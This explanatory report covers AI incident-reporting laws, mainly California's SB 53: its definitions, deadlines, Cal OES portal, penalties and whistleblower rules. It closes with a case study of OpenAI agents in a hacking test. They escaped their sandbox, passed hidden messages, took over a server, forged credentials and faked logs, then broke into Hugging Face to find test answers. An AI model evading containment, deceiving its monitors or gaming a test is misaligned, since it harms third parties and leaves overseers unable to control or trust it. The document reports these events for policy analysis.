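# Reporting AI Incidents to Government: Developer Duties and Public Channels

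## Who can report an AI incident, and why laws ask for more than one source

An AI incident report is a notice that an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. Researchers and volunteers have collected these reports in public databases for years, largely from news stories. More recently, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents to a public authority. Some of these laws also give everyone else a way to report. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

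Suppose a pharmacy's website has a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and it tells a customer to take ten times the right dose. If the customer takes that dose and ends up in hospital, the event is an incident. If the pharmacist notices the wrong dose at the counter and corrects it, the event is a near miss, because it caused no reportable harm but foreseeably could have. The hazard behind both is the chatbot's tendency to misplace decimal points, which exists even before anyone asks about a dose.

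Specialists disagree about whether a near miss counts as an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that has tried to standardise the terms, reserves "incident" for actual harm in *Name it to tame it*. It calls a potentially harmful event a hazard, which would include the pharmacist's catch. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat near misses as a kind of incident. The definition affects how many events are reported to an authority. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of the reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. A rule that required reports only of serious harm would have missed nearly all of them.

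### What the reports are for

Governments want incident reports for early warning, enforcement and learning across an industry. An early report lets an authority act on a danger in time, for example by alerting other possible victims. Reports also help authorities hold companies responsible for harm they have caused, and help other developers find out about a weakness before their own systems fail in the same way.

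These purposes conflict. Early warning favours a quick, incomplete notice, while learning needs a careful account of causes, so a law can allow a short report first and an amended one later. The conflict between learning and enforcement is harder to resolve. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine American safety-critical industries and found that few systems serve both purposes, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes.

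American aviation separates incident reporting from enforcement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, has the space agency NASA run a voluntary reporting system. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA, with some exceptions, cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The federal railroad regulator set up a similar system, also under NASA, but only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part, so protection from punishment is evidently not enough by itself to get companies to participate.

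Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023) of American laws that require companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. Under these laws, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because the prospect of reporting made firms more careful.

### What each source can see

A developer is best placed to identify the causes of an incident because it holds the logs, internal test results and training history. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) contrasts this with public databases, which rely only on press coverage and voluntary submissions. The paper also notes that while the records stay inside the company, nobody outside can analyse them or hold the developer to account.

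A developer has a limited view of its system's effects. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that the downstream effects of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, may be invisible to the companies that run them. Automatic monitoring also misses some faults in the services themselves. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in other cloud services. These incidents were service faults rather than injuries. The share reported by people may well fall as monitoring matures, since nearly half of the services were still in development or preview.

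Companies also have reasons not to report. A report can bring a fine or a lawsuit, and it can show a competitor how a product works. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists concern about exposing intellectual property as a cause of under-reporting, though it also points to European aviation rules, which combine a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the person reporting. Companies can also avoid reporting when a law's definitions are unclear or have gaps. According to Wei and Heim, Kesari's study found that where state laws exempted encrypted data from breach notification, companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

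Employees can make up for some of this, since they may know what the company knows and disagree with its decision not to report. Fear is the main obstacle. Wei and Heim cite research from other industries in which fear of identification and reprisal was a primary reason for silence, and the fear persisted even in anonymous systems. Legal protection also has gaps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that many whistleblower laws focus on violations of the law, whereas a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may be taking a serious risk without breaking the law. California's law now gives special protection to covered employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of the incidents that developers must report. Other staff have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

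Users, victims, researchers and journalists see the harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that some harms, especially those spread thinly over many people, may be undetectable to the company that provides or runs the system and come to light only if the people affected speak up. But outsiders usually don't know the cause. The pharmacy's customer knows that the dose was wrong but not why, and probably doesn't know whose model the chatbot runs on, since the pharmacy may have bought the chatbot from a firm that rents models from several developers.

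Outsiders have less reason than a developer to hide an incident, but they may not think to tell a government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time, to the manufacturer 26 percent and to a government agency 10 percent. An open channel can also fill with complaints unrelated to safety, so *Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists filters against spurious reports as a requirement for a reporting system.

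Most of the evidence for combining sources comes from older industries. Wei and Heim describe a study estimating that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone accounted for 7 percent of the reports and added information to another 7 percent that others had already filed. AI reports may be harder to combine. A bird strike involves an identifiable aircraft at a known time, but two people misled by the same model may have used different apps and not know that their cases are connected.

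### The California Report

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, and asked a group of academics to advise on an alternative. Bommasani and colleagues published the group's final report in June 2025. They argued for adverse event reporting, a term from medicine, because even a perfectly designed safety policy cannot prevent every bad outcome. Government therefore needs to learn what happens after a model's release, and a reporting system lets it do so without listing every possible harm in advance. They expected the burden to be modest, because a company has to do the work only when something has happened.

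They acknowledged that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and that broad criteria can bury serious reports under trivial ones. They also noted the expense of processing reports. Handling compulsory cyber-incident reports at the federal level is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. They advised starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms, revising it as reports accumulate, and combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, had already proposed a similar mixture.

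Senator Scott Wiener's office acknowledged in *What They Are Saying* (2025) that the group endorsed no particular bill. But Wiener's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, was an attempt to put the group's recommendations into effect, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) credit SB 53 with inspiring the similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. As they describe it, the law trusts companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence because companies hold much of the expertise, and public bodies check the claims. A year after the law passed, they still list getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks.

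### The terms in the laws

A developer report is one that a law requires an AI developer to make to a public authority about an incident involving its own model. A public report is one that anyone outside the developer, such as a user, victim or researcher, makes to an authority.

The three state laws share their main definitions, which appear in full in the copy of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. New York adopted the same thresholds late in its legislative process, as the law firm Wiley explains in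 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

These laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

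Developers must report critical safety incidents, which the laws limit to four kinds of event. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

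The EU's AI Act uses a different trigger, the serious incident, which it defines by harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition requires actual harm, whereas the American one also covers deception that has not yet harmed anyone. Most other near misses fall outside both definitions. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), who receives a report in Europe depends on the product. Reports about general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, go to the EU's AI Office. Reports about high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, go to the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act's rules on AI systems.

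A federal equivalence clause lets a developer satisfy a state's reporting duty by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated. Such clauses matter because the federal government may still set its own standard.

### Five questions, and when the clock starts

We can analyze any of these laws by asking five questions: which events it covers, who must report them and who merely may, which authority receives the report, when the report is due, and what enforcement follows if a developer doesn't report.

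A reporting deadline is the time a developer has to report, counted from a legal starting point such as discovery or reasonable belief. The starting point can matter as much as the length, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Suppose a frontier model doing a routine job inside the company that built it falsifies the activity logs the company uses for monitoring. Whether this counts as a critical safety incident depends on a judgement about catastrophic risk, and that judgement takes time.

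| Invented date, 2027 | What happens | 15 days from then | 72 hours from then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The model falsifies the logs | 16 March | 4 March |
| 9 March | A routine check detects a mismatch | 24 March | 12 March |
| 12 March | An engineer's memo sets out facts that point to deception | 27 March | 15 March |
| 23 March | The safety team finds that the event qualifies | 7 April | 26 March |
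| 25 March | The developer files its report | – | – |

The report is a day late under a 15-day deadline that starts at detection. It is a day early under a 72-hour deadline that starts at the safety team's finding, so the shorter deadline is the more lenient one here. If the 72 hours start at the engineer's memo instead, the report is ten days late.

Real laws differ on when the clock starts. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which could mean 9 March, 23 March or something in between. New York's statute, as published by the State Senate, starts the 72 hours at a determination that an incident has occurred, or when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the text before final passage), uses only the reasonable-belief test. If the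 clock started only with the developer's own finding, a company could take six months to decide and still report on time. The reasonable-belief test prevents this on paper, but to enforce it an authority has to show what the company's staff knew on 12 March, and the memo that proves it is in the developer's own files.

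## California's law: one portal, two kinds of reporter

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters, to set up one mechanism for reporting critical safety incidents (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.13). Frontier developers and members of the public both use it and must describe the same kind of event, but Cal OES does not have to treat their reports the same way.

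### Four kinds of incident

The Act's closed list has four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, loss of control, a catastrophic risk that has come true, and a model's deception of its developer. For stolen weights and loss of control, one injured person is enough, but the requirement about what caused the injury is harder to meet. For example, a pharmacy customer might end up in hospital after a chatbot recommends ten times the right dose. Nobody has stolen the model's weights, and the model has not deceived its developer. The dosing error is not obviously a loss of control either, though the Act does not define that term. The case is therefore probably not a critical safety incident.

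Most large disasters would be reportable only if they qualified as a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share value does not count. The Act also excludes harm from information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. If a model acting without supervision broke into a hospital chain's network and caused $900 million in damage but no injuries, its developer could argue that it had nothing to report under this heading.

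The text can be read either way on whether the harm itself has to reach these figures. Suppose a pathogen made with a model's expert help kills six people before doctors contain it. A lawyer could argue that six deaths are enough, because the risk of mass death was real and partly came true. Another could reply that a catastrophic risk has not materialised until the catastrophe has happened.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, but the state said the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

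Bommasani and colleagues had advised the state to start with a narrow set of harms and revise it as reports accumulated. The Act requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department took comments on these until June 2026. The yearly review does not cover "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk". The Legislature can amend those two definitions at any time, but no agency is responsible for telling it if they are too narrow.

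### Filing a report

The mechanism must collect four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. Cal OES can ask for more. A developer can supply all four without much trouble, but a member of the public may struggle with two of them. Explaining why an incident qualifies requires applying the legal definition, and outsiders rarely know how a company uses its models internally.

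A developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations complained that this left no room for an investigation, since a company might not have all the facts by then. The Act partly answers this complaint, because the first report need only be short and the developer may amend it after learning more. The Act also encourages reports about less powerful models but doesn't require them.

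The Act imposes no general duty to look for incidents. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Smaller frontier developers have no such obligation, and one that monitors its models lightly will find fewer incidents to report.

A developer that learns that a critical safety incident could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES is still due within the 15 days. The 24-hour rule came out of a legislative hearing in July 2025, when the bill still sent reports to the Attorney General. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that hearing, argues that law enforcement could respond to an imminent threat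 more quickly and effectively. It gives the example of a developer detecting that its model has helped to develop a bioweapon.

On a literal reading, the Act may not cover that example. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and the Act's list of these does not easily cover a weapon that has not yet harmed anyone, or stolen weights held by a group planning an attack. Only the deception category can trigger the rule before any harm occurs. A responsible company would call the police anyway, but the law was supposed to require a report from companies that might hesitate.

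### The portal

Cal OES takes reports through an online portal. Developers and the public reach it through the same link or QR code on a web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where Cal OES promises confidential submission. In May 2026 the page was in the California Cybersecurity Integration Center section of the agency's site. The portal also accepts summaries of any assessments that large frontier developers make of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

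The page seems to be written mainly for developers. Its background section repeats three of the Act's opening findings, on California's lead in AI, the technology's benefits and the need for mandatory reporting by developers. The only provision the page quotes concerns the risk summaries. The page has no plain explanation of what a critical safety incident is, so a visitor has to follow a link to the bill and find the definition. It also has no information about what happens after submission, such as whether the sender gets a receipt.

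### "Shall review" and "may review"

Under the Act, Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers and "may review" reports from the public. It must therefore read every developer report, but it can legally read all, some or none of the public ones, and the Act has no criteria for deciding which to read.

The distinction was already in the July 2025 draft, and the committee's analysis describes it without giving a reason. The likely reason is the volume of public reports. Few companies train models on this scale, but anyone can fill in a form, and many of the forms will concern things that no emergency office can act on, so some sorting is unavoidable. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. One of their co-authors has since joined Cal OES.

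The Act requires Cal OES to review developer reports, but it sets no deadline and does not define what the review involves. It gives Cal OES no power to demand records from a developer or to order changes. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but do not have to.

| | Frontier developer | Member of the public |
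|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Yes | No |
| What qualifies | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, plus 24-hour notice to a suitable authority in an emergency | None |
| Review by Cal OES | Required | Optional |
| Acknowledgement or follow-up | None in the Act | None in the Act |
| Open to public records requests | No | No |
| Counted in the annual summary | Yes, after review | Only if Cal OES chooses to review it |

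The last row has the largest consequences. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its later analysis of September 2025, described this as a summary of all critical incident reports, but the Act limits the report to incidents that Cal OES has reviewed.

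Suppose that in 2027 developers file three reports and the public files 400. Cal OES reads all three developer reports and 50 of the public ones, and finds that two of those 50 describe critical safety incidents that no developer has reported. The summary would then cover five incidents. The 350 unread reports would not appear in it, and a legislator could not tell whether the public had sent in 50 reports or 5,000. If 30 of the unread reports described the same model injuring people in the same way, the summary would not show that either. Cal OES could add a count of every report it received, since nothing in the Act forbids one, and doing so would take very little work.

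*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California Agency Reports' online register of reports that state agencies must file, lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027 and showed nothing filed as of August 2026. Cal OES does not appear to have published early figures on how many incident reports either group has submitted during the Act's first year.

The public can't fill the gap with a records request, because the Act exempts critical safety incident reports, internal risk assessments and reports from covered employees from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature's stated reason was that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That concern is reasonable for a report that describes an unrepaired weakness, but the exemption has no time limit, so it also covers reports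 about problems the developer fixed years ago.

### What a public reporter does not get

Someone who files a public report has no right under the Act to an acknowledgement, a reference number or a decision. Cal OES does not have to ask the developer to respond to the allegation, or tell the sender whether anyone read the report. If Cal OES sets the report aside, the sender has no way to ask it to reconsider.

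The Act doesn't protect outside reporters from retaliation either, because its whistleblower rules apply only to employees. An outside security researcher who reports a dangerous model might lose access to it or be sued for breaking the terms of use, and the Act would give them no defence.

The portal accepts reports confidentially and the public cannot request them, but Cal OES may share them within government. Before doing so, it must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. This list does not include the reporter's identity. However, when the Attorney General publishes a yearly summary of employee reports, it may not include anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality.

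Anyone who files a report remains free to publish their own account. An outsider's report may go unread, so a journalist could be a more reliable audience.

### Penalties

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to follow its own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Even for the smallest company subject to the penalty, with revenue just above $500 million a year, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

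Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have the same duty to report but face no penalty under the Act for ignoring it. This group may be small, since training a model of this size costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a company can raise that money from investors long before it earns it from customers. The threshold also applies to revenue from the preceding calendar year. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not be subject to the penalty until 2028, and might well be running one of the most capable models in the world before then.

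A missing incident report is also hard to detect, because the reports are confidential and outsiders cannot know whether one exists. The one set of alleged violations that outsiders have documented in detail could be identified from public documents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes that analysis by the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it would place each new model in a risk tier for four categories of danger, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the documents that accompanied three later releases and alleged at least three violations of the Act. OpenAI replied that it was confident of its compliance.

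Public reports could help here, since a victim's report of an incident the developer never mentioned is evidence of a violation. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies have disclosed some escapes by their agents only after independent researchers discovered them, though many of those events may have fallen below the Act's threshold. But public reports go to Cal OES, which doesn't have to read them, and only the Attorney General can sue. The Act allows Cal OES to forward a report to an appropriate state agency but doesn't require it to.

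The Act's duties add to existing ones, so the Attorney General can also use other laws. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and Reuters, the suit relies on public nuisance and on California's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Those claims do not depend on whether the break-in was a critical safety incident.

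### Employees, and the company's own contact point

Covered employees may bypass the portal and take information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The developer may not punish them for this or use a contract to stop them. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. They can report a hazard before any incident occurs, for example if an engineer finds that a model could soon evade the company's control.

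Cal OES is not on the list of protected recipients. A covered employee who used the public portal would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law for protection, so reporting to the Attorney General is safer.

That choice also gives employees some guarantees that members of the public lack. Employees can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. State law requires the Attorney General to refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation, and to keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. Directors and officers who are not accused of wrongdoing see these disclosures every quarter. If an employee claims retaliation and shows that the disclosure was probably a contributing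 factor, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

The whistleblower chapter has its own, wider definition of critical safety incident. It covers theft of weights that damages only property, and it applies to general-purpose models below the frontier threshold. This does not expand what developers must report, because the chapter uses the term only to help determine which employees are covered.

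The law does not protect contractors, although the July draft would have protected them along with freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members. The trade associations argued that treating contractors as employees for this purpose could lead to their misclassification later, and they worried about trade secrets. Outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) are often the outsiders who know a model best. The committee noted in September that excluding contractors would leave them unprotected.

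Members of the public can also report an incident to the developer. Whenever a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that includes a way to contact the company. The Act does not require the company to answer or to pass anything on to Cal OES, but a message could still have legal effect. If a user tells a company that its model has injured someone after a loss of control, and staff read the message and confirm it, the company has arguably discovered a critical safety incident. It then has 15 days to report the incident to Cal OES, which must review the report. However, the company decides whether the event qualifies. A careful outsider might therefore write to both the company and Cal OES, and keep a dated copy of the message to the company.

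### Meeting a federal standard instead

Supporters and opponents of the bill both said they would prefer national rules. The Act makes room for them through a federal equivalence clause, which works in steps:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.
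2. A developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to comply by meeting that standard.
3. As long as the developer meets the federal standard, it counts as complying with California's reporting section.
4. If it fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California's Act.

The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration, or when Cal OES revokes the designation, which it must do if the federal standard stops qualifying.

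The clause includes guidance documents, and federal guidance is often voluntary. A large developer that declared its intent to follow designated guidance would take on an obligation that California's Attorney General could enforce. A qualifying federal standard does not have to require any reporting to California, so Cal OES could stop receiving reports of incidents that it now hears about directly, and its annual summary would shrink. Members of the public could still report incidents, since the clause changes only what developers must do. Their reports, which Cal OES has no duty to read, could then become its main direct source of information.

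The equivalence clause lets California decide whether a federal standard is good enough. It is separate from federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides a state one whether or not the state agrees. The Act's only provision on pre-emption is that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### How the drafts changed

The bill looked quite different two months before it passed. The committee's two analyses make it possible to follow the changes.

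| | Draft of 8 July 2025 | With the amendments agreed for the 16 July hearing | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Attorney General | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Theft of or tampering with weights | Always reportable | Always reportable | Only with death or bodily injury |
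| Loss of control | Death, injury or financial loss | Death, injury or property loss | Death or bodily injury |
| A model reaching one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | Unspecified | $10 million, for repeated knowing violations that create serious danger | $1 million |

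In July the committee strengthened the bill. It wanted developers to report when a model first crossed a danger threshold, so the state would have learned of a risk before anyone was hurt. It also added the annual summary because it feared that decision-makers who could respond to a threat would otherwise never hear about it. The same amendments lowered the casualty figure from 100 to 50, but the committee did not explain why in its discussion of them.

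By September most of the changes went the other way, and the committee wrote that their purpose was "to address opposition concerns". Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, had argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that companies might face liability for what a model could enable rather than what it had demonstrably done. The limits on stolen weights and loss of control fit that argument, since both categories now require someone to be hurt. This is a serious drawback for stolen weights, because a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under the July text the state would have learned of the theft within 15 days, but under the Act it may learn only after the first injury.

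The trade associations also objected to the phrase "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" in the definition of catastrophic risk, which they said vastly expanded the bill. The Act has only "single incident", which particularly affects public reporters. Sidhu and colleagues expect harm that a model does to many people a little at a time, in separate conversations, to surface only through the people affected. Such harm will be hard to count as a single incident, however many people it reaches.

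The associations also complained that developers cannot sensibly report incidents in products that other firms build on their models. The Act does not expressly exempt such products. Developers must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" their frontier models, but only once they discover it.

The committee did not explain the final choice of Cal OES in its analyses. In July it had asked whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat, and an emergency office is a natural choice for that role. The move also separates the office that receives reports from the one that can sue, a little like NASA collecting aviation reports for the FAA. The resemblance is limited because nothing in the Act prevents Cal OES from forwarding a developer's report to the Attorney General, or the Attorney General from using it against the developer.

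The committee strongly supported the audit requirement, comparing a system without independent checks to letting students grade their own exams. It proposed waiting until 2030 because, as others had pointed out in public comments on the California Report, the auditing industry was immature and lacked agreed standards. The requirement was dropped anyway. For incident reporting, this removed the only outsider with a right to see a company's records. An auditor checking whether a developer had followed its own procedures for monitoring incidents might well have found an incident the developer never reported.

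The industry got a lower maximum penalty but no time to correct violations. The trade associations had called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for a 60-day correction period. The July amendments included a 30-day period for a first minor violation, with a $10,000 cap, but the Act only makes the amount depend on severity.

Supporters accepted the narrower bill. Secure AI Project, one of its sponsors, had argued in July that companies were managing these risks without any requirement to report serious incidents, and praised the "tightly defined" list. Anthropic wrote in September that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did, and that without the bill, companies could be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

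Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked for an amendment to the Act in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Act does not currently require developers to look for incidents, and the proposal would add that duty.

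## The Hugging Face break-in: an incident the law did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models worked as agents in a closed test environment, and OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computer systems, to measure the most they could do. Some of the agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

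Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company later found that the only customer content involved was five datasets apparently linked to such tests. There were no reports of injuries. But no human had directed the attack, and it became the first serious test of California's reporting duty, then about six months old.

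### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs leave each other messages on an internal server, and some reach the internet | An OpenAI team notices both |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a hacking test whose agents are using the server as a message board | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
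| 5–7 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the server. They repair it, and testing resumes | OpenAI's security team, which tells the server software's maker about the flaw |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion early that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but not whose model was responsible |
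| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Neither company sees the connection |
| 19 July | An alert reveals suspicious activity inside OpenAI's systems | OpenAI, which does not yet link it to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about credentials it has found, and the two compare evidence | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
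| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports | The public, now including the earlier warning signs |

OpenAI's staff therefore had three warnings before the break-in. The company concedes that, in hindsight, it should have responded faster to some early signals. It also says that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Under a law whose deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, the start of the deadline would depend on which of these people's knowledge counts as the company's.

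The victim's evidence was essential because each company had only part of the evidence, and they had to talk directly to put it together. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which is true of the activity on its own systems. Responders made the link to Hugging Face a day later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and asked about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

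OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The incident report that the European Commission has confirmed receiving from OpenAI concerns a different event. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant website in the spring and used it to pass messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson would not say when OpenAI filed that report. No similar notice about Hugging Face appears to be public, and Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU's AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market.

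### Three categories that required more harm

California's reporting duty applies to frontier models. OpenAI describes the unreleased model that drove most of the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, so it is very probably a frontier model. In that case, OpenAI had to report the attack only if it fit one of the Act's four categories of critical safety incident.

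The break-in hurt nobody, so it falls outside the category for stolen or altered model weights, which covers only incidents where someone is hurt. Hugging Face also found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its platform.

The incident seems to fit the loss of control category most clearly, because the agents left the environment built to contain them and attacked a company that had no part in the test. At a legislative hearing in August, OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, said that "loss of control" has technical and legal meanings, which depend partly on whether a model was pursuing its assigned objective and whether humans could contain it. He declined to classify the incident while the investigation continued. The Act leaves room for that argument, but it makes no difference here because nobody was injured. Under the July 2025 drafts, the cost to Hugging Face of rebuilding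 compromised machines and hiring forensic specialists might well have been enough harm to qualify.

The remaining harm-based category is a catastrophic risk that has come true. The break-in closely fits part of the definition, because a model that had evaded its developer's control carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But it lacked the necessary scale, since nothing published about Hugging Face's losses comes near $1 billion.

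The looser reading of this category, which accepts smaller harm, would not make it much easier to cover the break-in. The agents held production credentials at a platform many other companies rely on, so they could conceivably have done much worse damage. But a lawyer would still have to show a foreseeable and material risk of a billion-dollar loss, even though the agents were apparently looking only for test answers.

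### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The remaining category, deception of the developer, is the only one that requires no injury or damage. Besides the deception itself, two conditions are in dispute here. The deception must take place outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The best evidence of deception comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another research group. OpenAI let both groups examine the agents' conduct. Mission Local reports that they found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. If the agents did this to mislead whoever was monitoring them, it is deception in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's technical report adds that agents forged administrator credentials, though that fooled a computer rather than a person.

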